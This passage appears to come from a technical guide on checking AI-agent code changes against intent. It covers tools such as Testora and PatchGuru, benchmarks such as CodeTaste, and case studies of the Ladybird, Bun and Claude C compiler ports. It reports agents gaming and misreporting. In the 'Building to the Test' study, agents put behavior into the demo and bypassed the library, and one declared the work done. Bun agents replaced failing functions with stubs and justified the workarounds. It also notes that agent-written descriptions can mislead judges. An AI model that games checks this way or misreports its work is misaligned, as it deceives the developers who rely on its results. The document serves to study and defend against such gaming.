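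Testora looks for the intent in the text that accompanies a pull request. Pradel (2025), in *Testora*, describes the process, which starts by skipping changes that affect only tests or documentation and changes to more than three source files. For the rest, it has four steps:

1. **Generate tests.** A language model receives the edits and the names of the changed functions. It writes ten examples of normal use and ten unusual cases, each of which prints its results. Testora asks twice with slightly different information, and ends up with about 30 distinct tests per pull request.
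2. **Run both versions.** Each test runs on the old and the new code in separate environments, and Testora compares everything it prints. If both versions stop with an error, Testora discards the test, since the test itself is probably at fault.
3. **Confirm and shrink.** Testora reruns any test that shows a difference, as described earlier, then deletes lines from the end of the test for as long as the difference remains.
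4. **Judge the difference.** A model receives the test, both outputs, the edits, the documentation of the functions involved, and the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It answers five questions. Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of wording or format? Is it due to randomness? Does the test use only public functions? Are its inputs legal? Does the difference match what the developer intended?

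Testora reports a difference only if all five answers indicate an unintended change. In one case, a pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, was meant to make an entropy function work with more kinds of arrays. On one list of 14 numbers, the function's result changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora reported a regression. The developers had already merged the change without noticing.

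In the final version, accepted for the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE, Testora found 19 regressions in four popular Python projects. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present to the developers, who confirmed 11 and fixed nine. Testora also found 11 pull requests that fixed a bug by accident. One, described as a "minor refactor", corrected a function that had been returning wrong results. An unintended difference can therefore be welcome, so somebody still has to decide whether to keep it.

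To measure the judging step separately, Pradel labeled 164 differences by hand, of which 25 were unintended. In the July 2025 revision, 55% of the differences that the model classified as unintended really were (its precision), and it found 67% of the unintended ones (its recall). An earlier preprint reported 58% precision and 60% recall. Both versions reported 19 regressions.

Without the judge, a person would have to read all 164 differences to find the 25 unintended ones. With it, the person reads about 31, of which about 17 are unintended, and misses the other eight. That is a good result for a team that would otherwise check nothing, but a poor one if the team plans to accept whatever the judge dismisses.

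Using a different model or fewer questions changed the balance but did not remove the problem:

| Model | Precision, one question | Recall, one question | Precision, five questions | Recall, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 80% | 55% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 64% | 71% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 36% | 83% | 42% |

Each of the five questions gives the model a chance to dismiss a real regression. If it had an independent 5% chance of answering each one wrongly, it would correctly flag only 77% of regressions. This may be why recall fell for both OpenAI models, though it rose slightly for DeepSeek-R1. The sample had only 25 unintended differences, so small gaps between the models are weak evidence that one is better than another. All three models are also old by now.

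### Meta's just-in-time tests

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, tried on systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code. A weak catch is a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. A strong catch is a weak catch that has found a real bug. In the invoice project, a test that expects $0.24 for three lines of $1.10 is a weak catch if the new code charges $0.25, and a strong catch only if the developer did not ask for the new rounding.

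The researchers compared two ways of finding weak catches. The simpler one, which they call "dodgy diff" (Meta calls a change a diff), treats every change as if it were a deliberately planted fault. A language model writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new, without trying to work out what the change was for.

The other method starts from the intent:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code.
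2. It lists mistakes that somebody could make while carrying out that purpose.
3. For each mistake, it creates a copy of the old code that contains it.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty copy.
5. The system runs those tests on the actual change and keeps any that fail.

For the request to tidy the invoice function, the model might list "rounds in the wrong place" as a risk. It would create a copy of the function that rounds once, on the total, and write a test using an invoice with three lines of $1.10. That test would fail on both the copy and the agent's version.

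The study covers 22,126 generated tests, but only 2,432 came from these two methods. The others came from older test generators that don't look at the change, including 13,001 from a method that found weak catches only by coincidence. The table compares the two methods with the most successful of the older ones:

| Method | Tests generated | Tests that were weak catches | Changes with at least one weak catch |
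|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the old code, written without seeing the change | 4,499 | 2.0% | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| "Dodgy diff" | 1,621 | 2.5% | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Inferred intent and risks | 811 | 6.4% | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

Inferring the intent nearly doubled the share of changes with a weak catch while using about half as many tests. But most weak catches were false alarms, so the 7.9% is not the share of changes with bugs.

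Meta sorted them using a set of rules and two scores from language models. Some rules recognize broken tests, such as those that use a badly built stand-in for another part of the program. Others flag a code change as suspicious, for instance when it alters behavior although its stated purpose was to refactor or remove unused code.

In a study of 600 weak catches, the models' scores cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. When the models rated a catch as a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues point out that almost all the catches were false alarms, so a judge that dismissed everything would also have scored well. The researchers believe the filter lost no real bugs, but they don't give a measured rate.

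The automatic judges also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two model-based scores reached 0.20 when identifying false alarms, and the rules agreed with either score slightly less than expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the judges detect different kinds of evidence. In support of this, all three were more likely to classify a difference as a real bug in changes that people had rejected or abandoned than in changes they had accepted, at least for tests from the simpler method. Still, with so little agreement, a team's choice of judge could change the verdict on a given difference.

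People made the final selection, picking out the most promising catches. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, they messaged 41 engineers to ask whether a particular change in behavior was intended. Eight of the 41 messages concerned real bugs, four of which would have caused severe failures. So about one in five was real, even after this selection and even though the system tests only changes that another model rates as risky.

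### Turning a description into an executable check

Testora's judge gives a verdict on each difference but produces no rule that a team can inspect or rerun. It also can't detect when an intended change is missing, because it only considers cases where the old and new code differ. For example, an agent that ignored the request to round tax on the total would pass.

Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, address both problems by having a model turn the description into a small program, which runs the old and new functions side by side and tests statements about their results. The statements are of three kinds. For the request to round on the total, they might be:

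- **Preserved behavior:** on one line of $10.00, both versions charge $0.75.
- **Changed behavior:** on three lines of $1.10, the old version charges $0.24 and the new one $0.25.
- **New behavior:** anything the old version couldn't do at all. This request has none.

PatchGuru uses the pull request's title, description and discussion, and any linked issue reports. The prompt for writing the first check includes the surrounding code but not the list of edits, so the model is less likely to copy a mistake from the change into the check. If the new code passes, the model adds more inputs and unusual cases to the check. If it fails, the model reviews the failure and decides whether the code or the check is wrong. If the old code fails the part of the check that describes its behavior, PatchGuru assumes the check is wrong and repairs it.

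Broadening the check exposed a bug in marshmallow, a data validation library. A pull request added support for local file addresses, but the new code accepted them only if they began with "file" in lowercase. The old and new code both rejected addresses beginning with "FILE", so comparing them would have found no difference. PatchGuru reported the bug because the pull request was meant to support file addresses, and capitalization should not matter.

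PatchGuru produced a working check for 336 of 400 merged pull requests from four Python projects. Each pull request edited exactly one function. The tool raised 39 warnings, and 24 (62%) were correct. The code was wrong in 17 of those cases, and the other seven involved an inaccurate description of code that behaved well. Twelve of the bugs were new to the developers, who confirmed all 12 and fixed 11.

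With Pradel's help, the researchers ran Testora on the same pull requests with the same model. It raised 22 warnings, of which seven (32%) were correct. Only two of its finds matched PatchGuru's, so the tools complement each other. The overlap was small partly because PatchGuru failed to produce a working check for 64 pull requests.

The team also tried the review feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads the change instead of testing it against a written check. On the 24 pull requests where PatchGuru had found a problem, Codex found 12. On 40 pull requests chosen at random, it raised 23 warnings, of which only two were right. That is about one real problem per 20 pull requests, close to PatchGuru's rate but with far more false alarms. The sample is too small for a firm comparison.

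Most of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms had little to do with intent. Eight came from inputs that could never occur in practice, and two from details of the environment. In three others, the check got the intended behavior wrong. In one of those, a pull request to the data library pandas asked for a certain way of displaying empty sets. PatchGuru identified this request, but its check expected a different format for the empty case, so it reported the requested behavior as a bug.

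*DIVE*, a tool built on PatchGuru, adds a search for unwanted differences. If the new code passes PatchGuru's check, DIVE looks for inputs on which the old and new functions disagree, running the functions up to 800 times or for up to five minutes. It groups similar differences, shortens the inputs, and repeats each test to remove flaky results. It then uses a model to judge up to eight groups against the description. In principle, this covers both kinds of fault in the table at the start of this section, since the written check can find missing changes and the search can find unwanted ones. DIVE's documentation mentions a benchmark of 703 pull requests but gives no detection rates, so there is no evidence yet that DIVE finds more faults than PatchGuru.

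Running time and cost are unlikely to stop a team from using these tools. PatchGuru took about 9 minutes and cost about seven cents per pull request, while Testora took about 12 minutes and cost less than a cent.

### Can a model's judgment of intent replace a person's?

The best argument for relying on a model is that these tools found bugs people had missed. All the pull requests in the PatchGuru study had already passed the projects' own tests and human review. The studies don't measure how well people would judge the same differences, so Testora's failure to catch a third of the unintended ones doesn't show that a person would do better. A person can also misread a description, and takes longer than a model to judge it.

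But a model can only judge a difference against the intent it has been given, and that information can be poor in several ways.

A description like "Improve the invoice calculation" is too vague to show whether $0.24 or $0.25 is intended. *Evaluating LLM based Regression Test Generation* found that adding an average of 18 words to commit messages that had not led its tool to a bug almost doubled the number of bugs the tool found. The tool was generating tests rather than judging differences, but a judge reading the same vague message has the same problem.

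Testora has no equivalent of FEAGENT's "unclear" verdict for such cases. It treats a difference as intended unless all five answers classify it as unintended.

Descriptions can also overstate what a change does. One pandas contributor described a pull request as enabling a way of selecting data, without mentioning that it worked only for tables with whole-number labels. PatchGuru reported the mismatch, and the researchers concluded that the description was wrong. The mismatch alone could not have shown whether to correct the description or the code.

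Testora relies on a change's title, description and commit messages, but when an agent submits the change, it often writes these too. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy the invoice function, and the agent moves the rounding step and writes "calculates tax on the invoice total for accuracy". Testora's judge passes the resulting one-cent difference because it matches the description. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent may have described what it did instead of what the developer asked for.

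Inferring the purpose from the code has the same weakness, since a model that reads the new rounding step may conclude that its purpose was to change the rounding. It is safer for the judge to work from the original request, as with classifying a change. A person should see any difference that the description mentions but the request doesn't. No one seems to have measured how often agent-written descriptions mislead these judges.

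The agent and the judge can make the same mistake, because even the original request leaves gaps, and two models with similar training may fill them in the same way. If both assume that tax is normally rounded on the total, the agent will make that change and the judge will approve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent and the judge each misread 10% of requests. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same request 1% of the time. If they always misread the same requests, this happens 10% of the time, and the judge catches none of the agent's misreadings.

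Using a different model as the judge should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. For one of its scores, Meta took the median rating from models made by three companies. If two of the three had made the same mistake, the median would still have been wrong.

Newer models will probably judge better than the models studied, most of which were small, cheap or already dated. They may also be better at recognizing unclear requests. But if nobody wrote down which rounding rule the company needs, a better model still has to guess or ask.

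On this evidence, a model is more useful for ranking and explaining differences than for dismissing them before a person sees them, because a reviewer can still reach a harmful difference that was ranked too low but will never see one that was dismissed.

### Asking a person about one difference

These tools can make the human judgment much smaller, even if they can't replace it. Instead of reading the whole change, the developer might see this:

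> Your request was "Tidy this function."
> For an invoice with three lines of $1.10, the tax was $0.24 and is now $0.25. Did you want this change?

Meta's engineers received questions of this kind, without any test code to read. They needed at most a few minutes to dismiss an intended change, and looked at the test only if the new behavior surprised them. Even at five minutes each, 41 answers would take less than three and a half hours, which is little time for finding eight bugs, four of them severe. This estimate excludes the time other engineers spent choosing which questions to send.

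Becker and colleagues note that an engineer can quickly tell whether a value should have changed from true to false, but may need far longer to tell whether some items in a large data structure should have changed order. Meta therefore prioritizes differences that are easy to dismiss, and can tolerate more false alarms among them. Shrinking the input also makes differences quicker to judge.

The question also has to go to someone who knows the answer. Meta asked engineers about changes they had just submitted, while the details were fresh. If an agent wrote the change, the developer who requested it may never have thought about rounding, and the right person to ask may work in accounting. Asking the agent would only produce another account of what it did.

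Developers may also stop thinking about the questions. At Meta, about four in five of the messages did not lead to a real bug, and a developer used to answering "yes" may start doing so automatically, much as people dismiss flaky tests. The question should offer at least three answers: the change was intended, it was unintended but welcome, or it is wrong. The second answer covers accidental fixes like those Testora found, which the team may want to move into a separate change and document.

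Finally, a "yes" applies only to the difference the developer was asked about. Approving $0.25 in tax on three lines of $1.10 doesn't approve a different result on refunds. The developer also can't answer separately for every invoice that changed, so the team can turn the answer into a rule: here, that the new tax must equal 7.5% of the total, rounded once. It can then check every invoice where the versions differ against the rule, and ask the developer only about those that break it.

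## Specification gaps: faulty work that passes every check

A developer can approve or reject a difference only if a check has found one. Some faulty work gets through because it breaks a requirement that no check expresses. Such a missing requirement is a specification gap. There are four main kinds, and the invoice program could have any of them:

| Gap | Example | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
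| Wrong old behavior | The law requires rounding on the total, but the old code rounds every line | The new code makes the same mistake |
| Missing observable | The new code writes card numbers to a log | The check records only the tax |
| Untried input or build setting | The new code fails on invoices with more than 255 lines | The longest test invoice has 40 lines |
| Unfinished task | The developer asked the agent to tidy a function, and the agent only added a comment | Both versions charge the same tax |

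A build setting is an option programmers choose when they compile a program. Most projects have a debug build, with extra checks for developers, and a release build, which omits those checks to run faster for users. The two can behave differently, so a test of one may miss a fault in the other.

A longer list of observables and a stronger test suite reduce the risk from missing observables and untried inputs, but not the risk from an unfinished task.

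### Testing whether a refactoring achieved anything

An empty change passes every preservation check. A nearly empty change is also likely to pass, because the less code an agent alters, the less behavior can differ. An agent that keeps failing a check can always pass it by undoing its changes.

A refactoring therefore also needs a test of its purpose. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, built such tests for 100 large refactorings that developers had carried out in open-source projects. On average, the developers had edited 92 files and 2,605 lines. For each refactoring, a coding agent wrote rules describing patterns in the code, which a program can search for automatically:

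- Reductive rules describe code that should disappear. Each one matches the project before the developers' refactoring but not after it.
- Additive rules describe code that should appear. Each one matches the project after the refactoring but not before it.

The average task has about 63 reductive rules and 18 additive ones. In one example, developers replaced calls to a central function with calls to a separate function for each kind of data. A reductive rule searches for the old call, and an additive rule searches for calls of the new form, with some freedom left to the agent in naming the functions.

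A change X then receives the score

A(X) = PASS(X) × IFR(X).

PASS(X) is 1 if the project's tests do no worse than they did on the old version and on the developers' version, and 0 otherwise. To allow for flaky tests, the researchers ran the tests five times on each version and took the worst results as the standard. IFR(X), the instruction-following rate, is the share of the rules that the changed code satisfies.

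If an agent changes nothing, PASS is 1, but IFR is 0 because the agent has neither removed the code it should have removed nor added the code it should have added. The score is therefore 0. A thorough reorganization that breaks the tests also scores 0.

Both parts of the score mattered. When the instructions described the refactoring in detail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules on average but passed the tests on only 43% of the tasks. It tended to run indiscriminate search-and-replace commands. GPT-5.2 made more targeted edits, satisfied 89% of the rules and passed the tests on 76% of the tasks, for an average score of 69.6%.

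In another version of the experiment, the instructions named only an area to improve and averaged 38 characters. The best score fell to 7.9%, but the changes rarely broke the tests, so a preservation check alone would have accepted most of them. In the cases the researchers examined, some agents fixated on a detail, such as a misspelled class name. Others added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

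A refactoring with a low score isn't necessarily bad, because the rules reflect what the original developers chose, and a different but equally good design could break them. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, but an empty change would pass the tests whichever model submitted it.

Before the agent starts, a team can write a few rules of its own that would reject an empty change. If the developer asks for the tax calculation to be put in one function, the rules might require that the 7.5% rate appear in only one place and that the invoice and refund code both call the new function.

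### A perfect score without the library

Coding agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task behind it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) observed this in *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study in which agents had to rebuild a working data table for web pages, moving it from one toolkit, React, to another, Angular. The new version had to be a library that other programs could reuse. The React version was the specification, including any bugs.

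The researchers used 222 tests, each checking that the Angular version matched the React version in one respect. The React version passes all of them. Agents never saw the tests' code, but in some runs they could run the tests and see each one's name and whether it passed. A library of this kind does nothing until a program uses it, so the tests operated a small demo application that was supposed to get its behavior from the library.

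The study covered GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs in which the demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not run the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| The agent could run them, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
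| The agent could run them, without that warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents built genuine libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviors. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those the agent put some of the behavior directly into the demo. The library's code for sorting, for example, was either missing or unused, so anyone who installed the library would not get the code that passed the tests. The other run, which scored 161, could have used the tests but never did, and its library was genuine.

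In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet its final message described the work as done.

The researchers found the problem by examining how each demo handled selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They confirmed it by disabling the library's code for one of these features and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run that used its library properly, 12 of the 29 failed after the same change.

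A team could check the tests for any port by disabling the new code and rerunning them, which works like mutation testing with one very large fault. If the tests still pass, they are not testing the new code.

All 222 tests were correct, but they checked what the table did, not whether the library did it. More tests of the same demo would not have helped. A team could prevent this by writing the demo for the agent, so that the agent has to put the behavior in the library. The researchers did something similar for the runs without test access. Those runs produced no demos, so the researchers wrote a small program around each library to score it.

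The study is small, with one task, two models and 18 runs, and does not establish how common the problem is. The researchers also changed other parts of the instructions when they removed the warning, so the effect of removing the warning alone is unclear.

Even the four high-scoring runs that used their libraries throughout, all by Claude, left out work that the tests didn't cover. None of them included a package manifest (the file needed to publish the library) or tests written by the agent. All three Claude runs without test access included both.

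### Three AI-written programs

Larger projects show how these gaps arise in practice. Ladybird is a web browser, Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and the third program is a C compiler from Anthropic. In 2026, the person in charge of each project published an account of how AI agents had written the code:

| | Ladybird | Bun | Anthropic's C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Port part of the JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust | Port Bun's Zig code to Rust | Write a new compiler in Rust |
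| Size | About 25,000 lines | Just over a million lines added | About 100,000 lines |
| Time | About two weeks | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Main standard | The old code's exact output | The project's existing tests | Compiler test suites and GCC |
| Human role | A developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts | A developer monitored the agents and read part of the code | A researcher built the tests and tools, and the agents mostly chose their own tasks |

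### Ladybird: identical output from old and new

When a browser loads a JavaScript program, it parses the text into a syntax tree, then translates the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that another part of the browser carries out. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a port of these first two steps.

Kling, who founded Ladybird, required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. All the syntax trees and bytecode matched. There were no regressions in 65,359 tests, including 52,898 from test262, a standard JavaScript test suite. Kling also browsed the web with the old and new code running in lockstep to confirm they gave the same output for every piece of JavaScript on the pages.

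The bytecode is unusually good to compare because the rest of the browser works from it. If the bytecode is the same, a web page's scripts should behave the same, so nobody has to list everything a page might do. The comparison doesn't measure the speed or memory use of the ported code itself, though Kling found no slowdown on the JavaScript benchmarks the project tracks.

The new code reproduces any mistakes in the old code's output, and the two versions could still differ on JavaScript that appeared in neither the tests nor the pages Kling visited. The count of zero regressions also dates from February 2026, when the port was new.

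Exact matching also leads to unnatural Rust. The Rust code imitates details of the C++ code, such as how it assigns storage to intermediate values, only so that the bytecode comes out identical. Kling acknowledges this and plans to simplify the code once the project is ready to retire the C++ version. If a simplification changes the bytecode, the team will need a looser comparison.

This method also suits some programs better than others. The ported code turns text into a data structure without using the network, the clock or the disk, whereas Bun uses all three.

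### Bun: a million lines and 19 known regressions

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger port. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. A pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did much of the port, with about 64 copies running at once. Sumner wanted to stop recurring memory faults, such as using memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these faults.

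Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Debian Linux, they make nearly 1.4 million checks. They caught many problems during the port, and two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14, every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests had run, tried some commands by hand, and merged the change.

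At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found faults in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, the new code freed memory that another component was still using. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read a lot of the new code alongside the old.

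Early on, Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile. They replaced the functions that failed with stubs, which are placeholders that pass the compiler without containing the real code. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

By July 8, the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

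One of these involved an assertion, a statement in the code that something must be true at that point. Zig's assertion is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of release builds, along with everything inside it. One of Bun's assertions contained a necessary call that added a file to the records Bun uses to reload a web page when a developer edits the code. The Rust release build skipped the call, which broke reloading for some projects, although debug builds still worked. This is an example of an untried build setting, because the tests evidently never checked this case in a release build.

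Another regression came from an input that the tests hadn't tried. UTF-16, a way of storing text, uses units of two bytes, so a valid file has an even number of bytes. Old Bun ignored an extra byte at the end of a file, but the Rust version crashed. A new program could reasonably reject such a damaged file, but somebody might depend on Bun accepting it, so the team made the Rust version ignore the extra byte too.

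A third regression combines several gaps. Bun keeps long file names in a list, with overflow blocks for when the list is full. In the old code, each block held 2,048 names. The port used 64 as a stand-in, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, but the 64 was still there after the merge. The maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. (These figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 blocks, since 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.)

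The agents had not finished the task, but no test used enough files to reveal this. The old Zig code also had an off-by-one error at the end of the list. The agents copied the error, and the lower limit meant that real projects could trigger it.

Running the old and new versions of Bun on ordinary projects would not have exposed this fault, because both can store a few hundred thousand names. A person reading the code could have caught it from the comment alone. A text search of the change for words such as "stand-in" and "placeholder" could also have caught it and would have taken almost no effort.

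A fourth fault affected only what users saw. In a list of available updates, Bun printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". The old code processed a message's color markers before inserting the name, but the new code processed them afterwards and misread a character at the end of the name's hyperlink. A test that checked which packages the command updated, but not what it printed, would have missed this. In that case, the printed text would be a missing observable.

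One test also failed because of an improvement. It required Bun to report an error for a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, since a parser can run out of working memory on such a file. The Rust parser needed less memory and read the file without an error.

By Sumner's count, version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. One was a memory leak. After 2,000 builds in a single process, the old version was using 6.7 GB of memory and the new one 0.6 GB. A strict comparison of the two versions would have reported fixes like these as failures.

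### The objection from Zig's creator

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to check a million unreviewed lines of Rust when the same tests missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Kelley created Zig, the language Bun abandoned, so neither side is neutral.

The objection is partly right. A long list of old bugs doesn't make the tests useless for checking a port, because a test suite can miss a bug that both versions share and still show that the port preserved everything else. But some old bugs probably survived because no test reached the situation that triggers them, and the tests would miss a new fault in the same situation. They missed at least 19 new faults. Calling the code "unreviewed" is an overstatement, since AI reviewers examined all of it and Sumner read a lot of it, though he doesn't claim that a person read every line.

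Running old and new Bun on the same large collection of real programs would have been a better check, because it doesn't depend on what earlier tests checked. It could have caught the crash on odd-length text if one of the programs had read a file containing such text. Sumner's account describes no such comparison, which would have been harder than for Ladybird because much of Bun's behavior depends on networks and timing.

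The team has since added continuous fuzzing of all Bun's parsers. By July, the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. If it looks only for crashes, it will miss a parser that reads a file wrongly without crashing. Sumner writes that before the port, the team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the team told Zig's developers it wasn't fuzzing anything.

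Kelley also objects that the work to shrink Bun's program file had nothing to do with the rewrite. Sumner attributes the first 3.8 to 6.8 MB of the reduction to the port and the rest to later work, some of which the team could presumably have done in Zig.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing its written porting guide, trial run on three files, AI reviewers and staged tests. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Sumner just entered one prompt and trusted the result, but it doesn't address Kelley's question about what the tests could have missed.

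### Faults reported after Bun's release

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed that a copy of Claude Code contained the new version. The port has therefore run on many computers, but they were all running the same program, which probably uses only some of Bun's features.

Other developers got a stable release, version 1.4, on August 20. Bun (2026) lists more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3 and many new features besides the port. Version 1.4.1 followed two weeks later, and Bun (2026) reports another 202 fixed issues in it.

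Most of those 202 entries describe problems other than faults in the port, such as differences from Node.js, the program that Bun aims to replace. The notes label about 15 as regressions in 1.4.0. In one, deleting a folder along with its contents raised an error. In another, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early.

Even these 15 regressions may not all come from the port, because the notes don't separate it from the other changes in 1.4. One regression affected arrays that contain themselves. The JavaScript engine normally handles arrays, and Bun takes its engine from the Safari browser and did not port it, so that fault probably has another cause. The port therefore caused at least the 19 regressions that Sumner reported and an unknown number of the later ones. If the team had released the port before adding new features, users could have identified more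 easily which regressions it caused.

### Anthropic's C compiler: a design that fits its tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch for just under $20,000. The compiler had no old version whose behavior it could preserve. Carlini used existing test suites and compared the result with GCC.

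Comparison with GCC let the agents work in parallel on compiling the Linux kernel. When they had hundreds of small tests to pass, each agent could work on a different one, but the kernel is one huge program, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault. Carlini wrote a tool that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the tool could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. Each agent could then work on different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled a particular pair of files, and finding those took further work.

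This comparison is looser than Ladybird's. Two good C compilers can translate the same program into different instructions, so Carlini checked only whether the finished kernel worked.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites. It could build Linux for three types of processor, along with several databases and the game Doom. Carlini also lists what it could not do, and several of the limitations are specification gaps:

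- On PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit in 32 KB. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for this part. Linux starts correctly, even though the compiler cannot do the whole job alone.
- With every optimization switched on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with none. Tests that compare only results would miss this.
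- It builds many projects but not all of them, so it cannot simply replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini warns that when agents work alone, people can easily see passing tests and assume the job is done, though it rarely is.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, reviews the project's source code as an outsider. Lattner calls the project real progress, comparable to a strong undergraduate team's early work, but says several design choices looked like attempts to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general. Lattner concludes that the compiler will not work well far beyond its test suite, and adds that its list of reported bugs appears to confirm this.

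Lattner's criticism is an expert's reading of the code, not a measured failure rate. It fits Carlini's own observation that new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. A more direct check would be a differential test against GCC on C programs the agents had never tried to compile. If the new compiler did much worse on these programs than on the tests the agents could run, that would support the criticism.

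## Deciding which changes can merge without a human reader

A team that decides case by case whether to read a change may read least when it is busiest. It is safer to write a merge rule in advance, setting out what evidence each class of change needs before it can merge (join the shared code) unread. The rule should cover:

- the class of change, which someone assigns from the original request
- the check the change must pass, including its inputs, observables and comparators
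- the minimum measured power of that check, meaning how many real inputs must match and what share of known faults it must catch
- the cost of a fault that gets through
- how the team would undo the change, and what damage would remain

For a refactoring of the invoice program, the rule might require the old and new versions to agree exactly on 3,000 randomly chosen real invoices and 300 refunds. It might also require the check to catch 95% of a set of faulty refactorings that the team collects from agents' past mistakes. The team could restore the old program in minutes but could not recall invoices already sent. For the first week, the rule might therefore require the old program to recalculate each invoice before the team sends it.

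The thresholds in this table are examples, not industry standards:

| Change | Required check | Minimum measured power | Cost of a fault, and undoing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Identical build | Covers every input | Almost none, easy to undo | Merge on the check alone |
| Simplifying the tax function | Equivalence proof | Covers every price in scope | Wrong bills, which the company can correct | Merge on the check alone |
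| Refactoring the invoice program | Comparison on replayed traffic | 3,000 matching real inputs, 95% of known faults caught | Wrong bills, which the company can correct | Merge, audit a sample, release in stages |
| Fixing refunds | Required result on refunds, old behavior elsewhere | As for a refactoring, outside refunds | Wrong refunds, which the company can correct | A person approves each kind of difference |
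| Adding a discount | Old behavior on invoices without the discount | As for a refactoring, on existing uses | Wrong prices, some of which customers may keep | A person reads the new code |
| Changing access rights or deleting data | All of the relevant checks | No score is enough | Leaked or lost data, possibly forever | A person must read the whole change |

If a change fits several rows, the strictest row applies. A refactoring that touches the login code belongs in the last row, even if the developer asked only for tidier code. Replayed traffic is weak evidence about access rights because it comes mostly from ordinary users, and attackers look for routes those users haven't tried.

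### How many faulty changes get through

Suppose agents submit 1,000 refactorings and 250 are faulty, close to the rate Dristi and Dwyer found with older models. The check wrongly flags 5% of the good changes, and people read everything it flags. The table compares a check that catches 95% of the faulty changes with one that catches 70%. Some counts end in .5 because they are averages.

| | Catches 95% | Catches 70% |
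|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 237.5 | 175 |
| Good changes flagged | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Total for people to read | 275 | 212.5 |
| Changes that pass | 725 | 787.5 |
| Faulty changes among those | 12.5 (1.7%) | 75 (9.5%) |

If the catch rate falls from 95% to 70%, six times as many faulty changes merge unread. People also have less to read, so a team that watched only its workload would think the process had improved.

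A random audit can reveal the problem. The team picks passed changes at random, without letting the agent know which, and has people read them closely. If 1.7% of passed changes are faulty, the chance that 100 audited changes include at least one faulty change is 1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. If readers notice only half of the faulty changes, the chance of finding one falls to about 57%.

Finding a single faulty change is weak evidence that the check has deteriorated, since audits of the stronger check would usually find at least one too. The number found is more informative. If readers notice every fault, an audit of 100 changes finds an average of 1.7 faulty ones with the stronger check and 9.5 with the weaker. A team could suspend unread merging whenever an audit finds five or more, which would happen in about 3% of audits with the stronger check and about 97% with the weaker.

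With the stronger check, the audit raises the number of changes people read from 275 to 375. The team should add each fault the audit finds to the collection of known faults and look for the same mistake in other merged changes.

### Keeping the author away from the check

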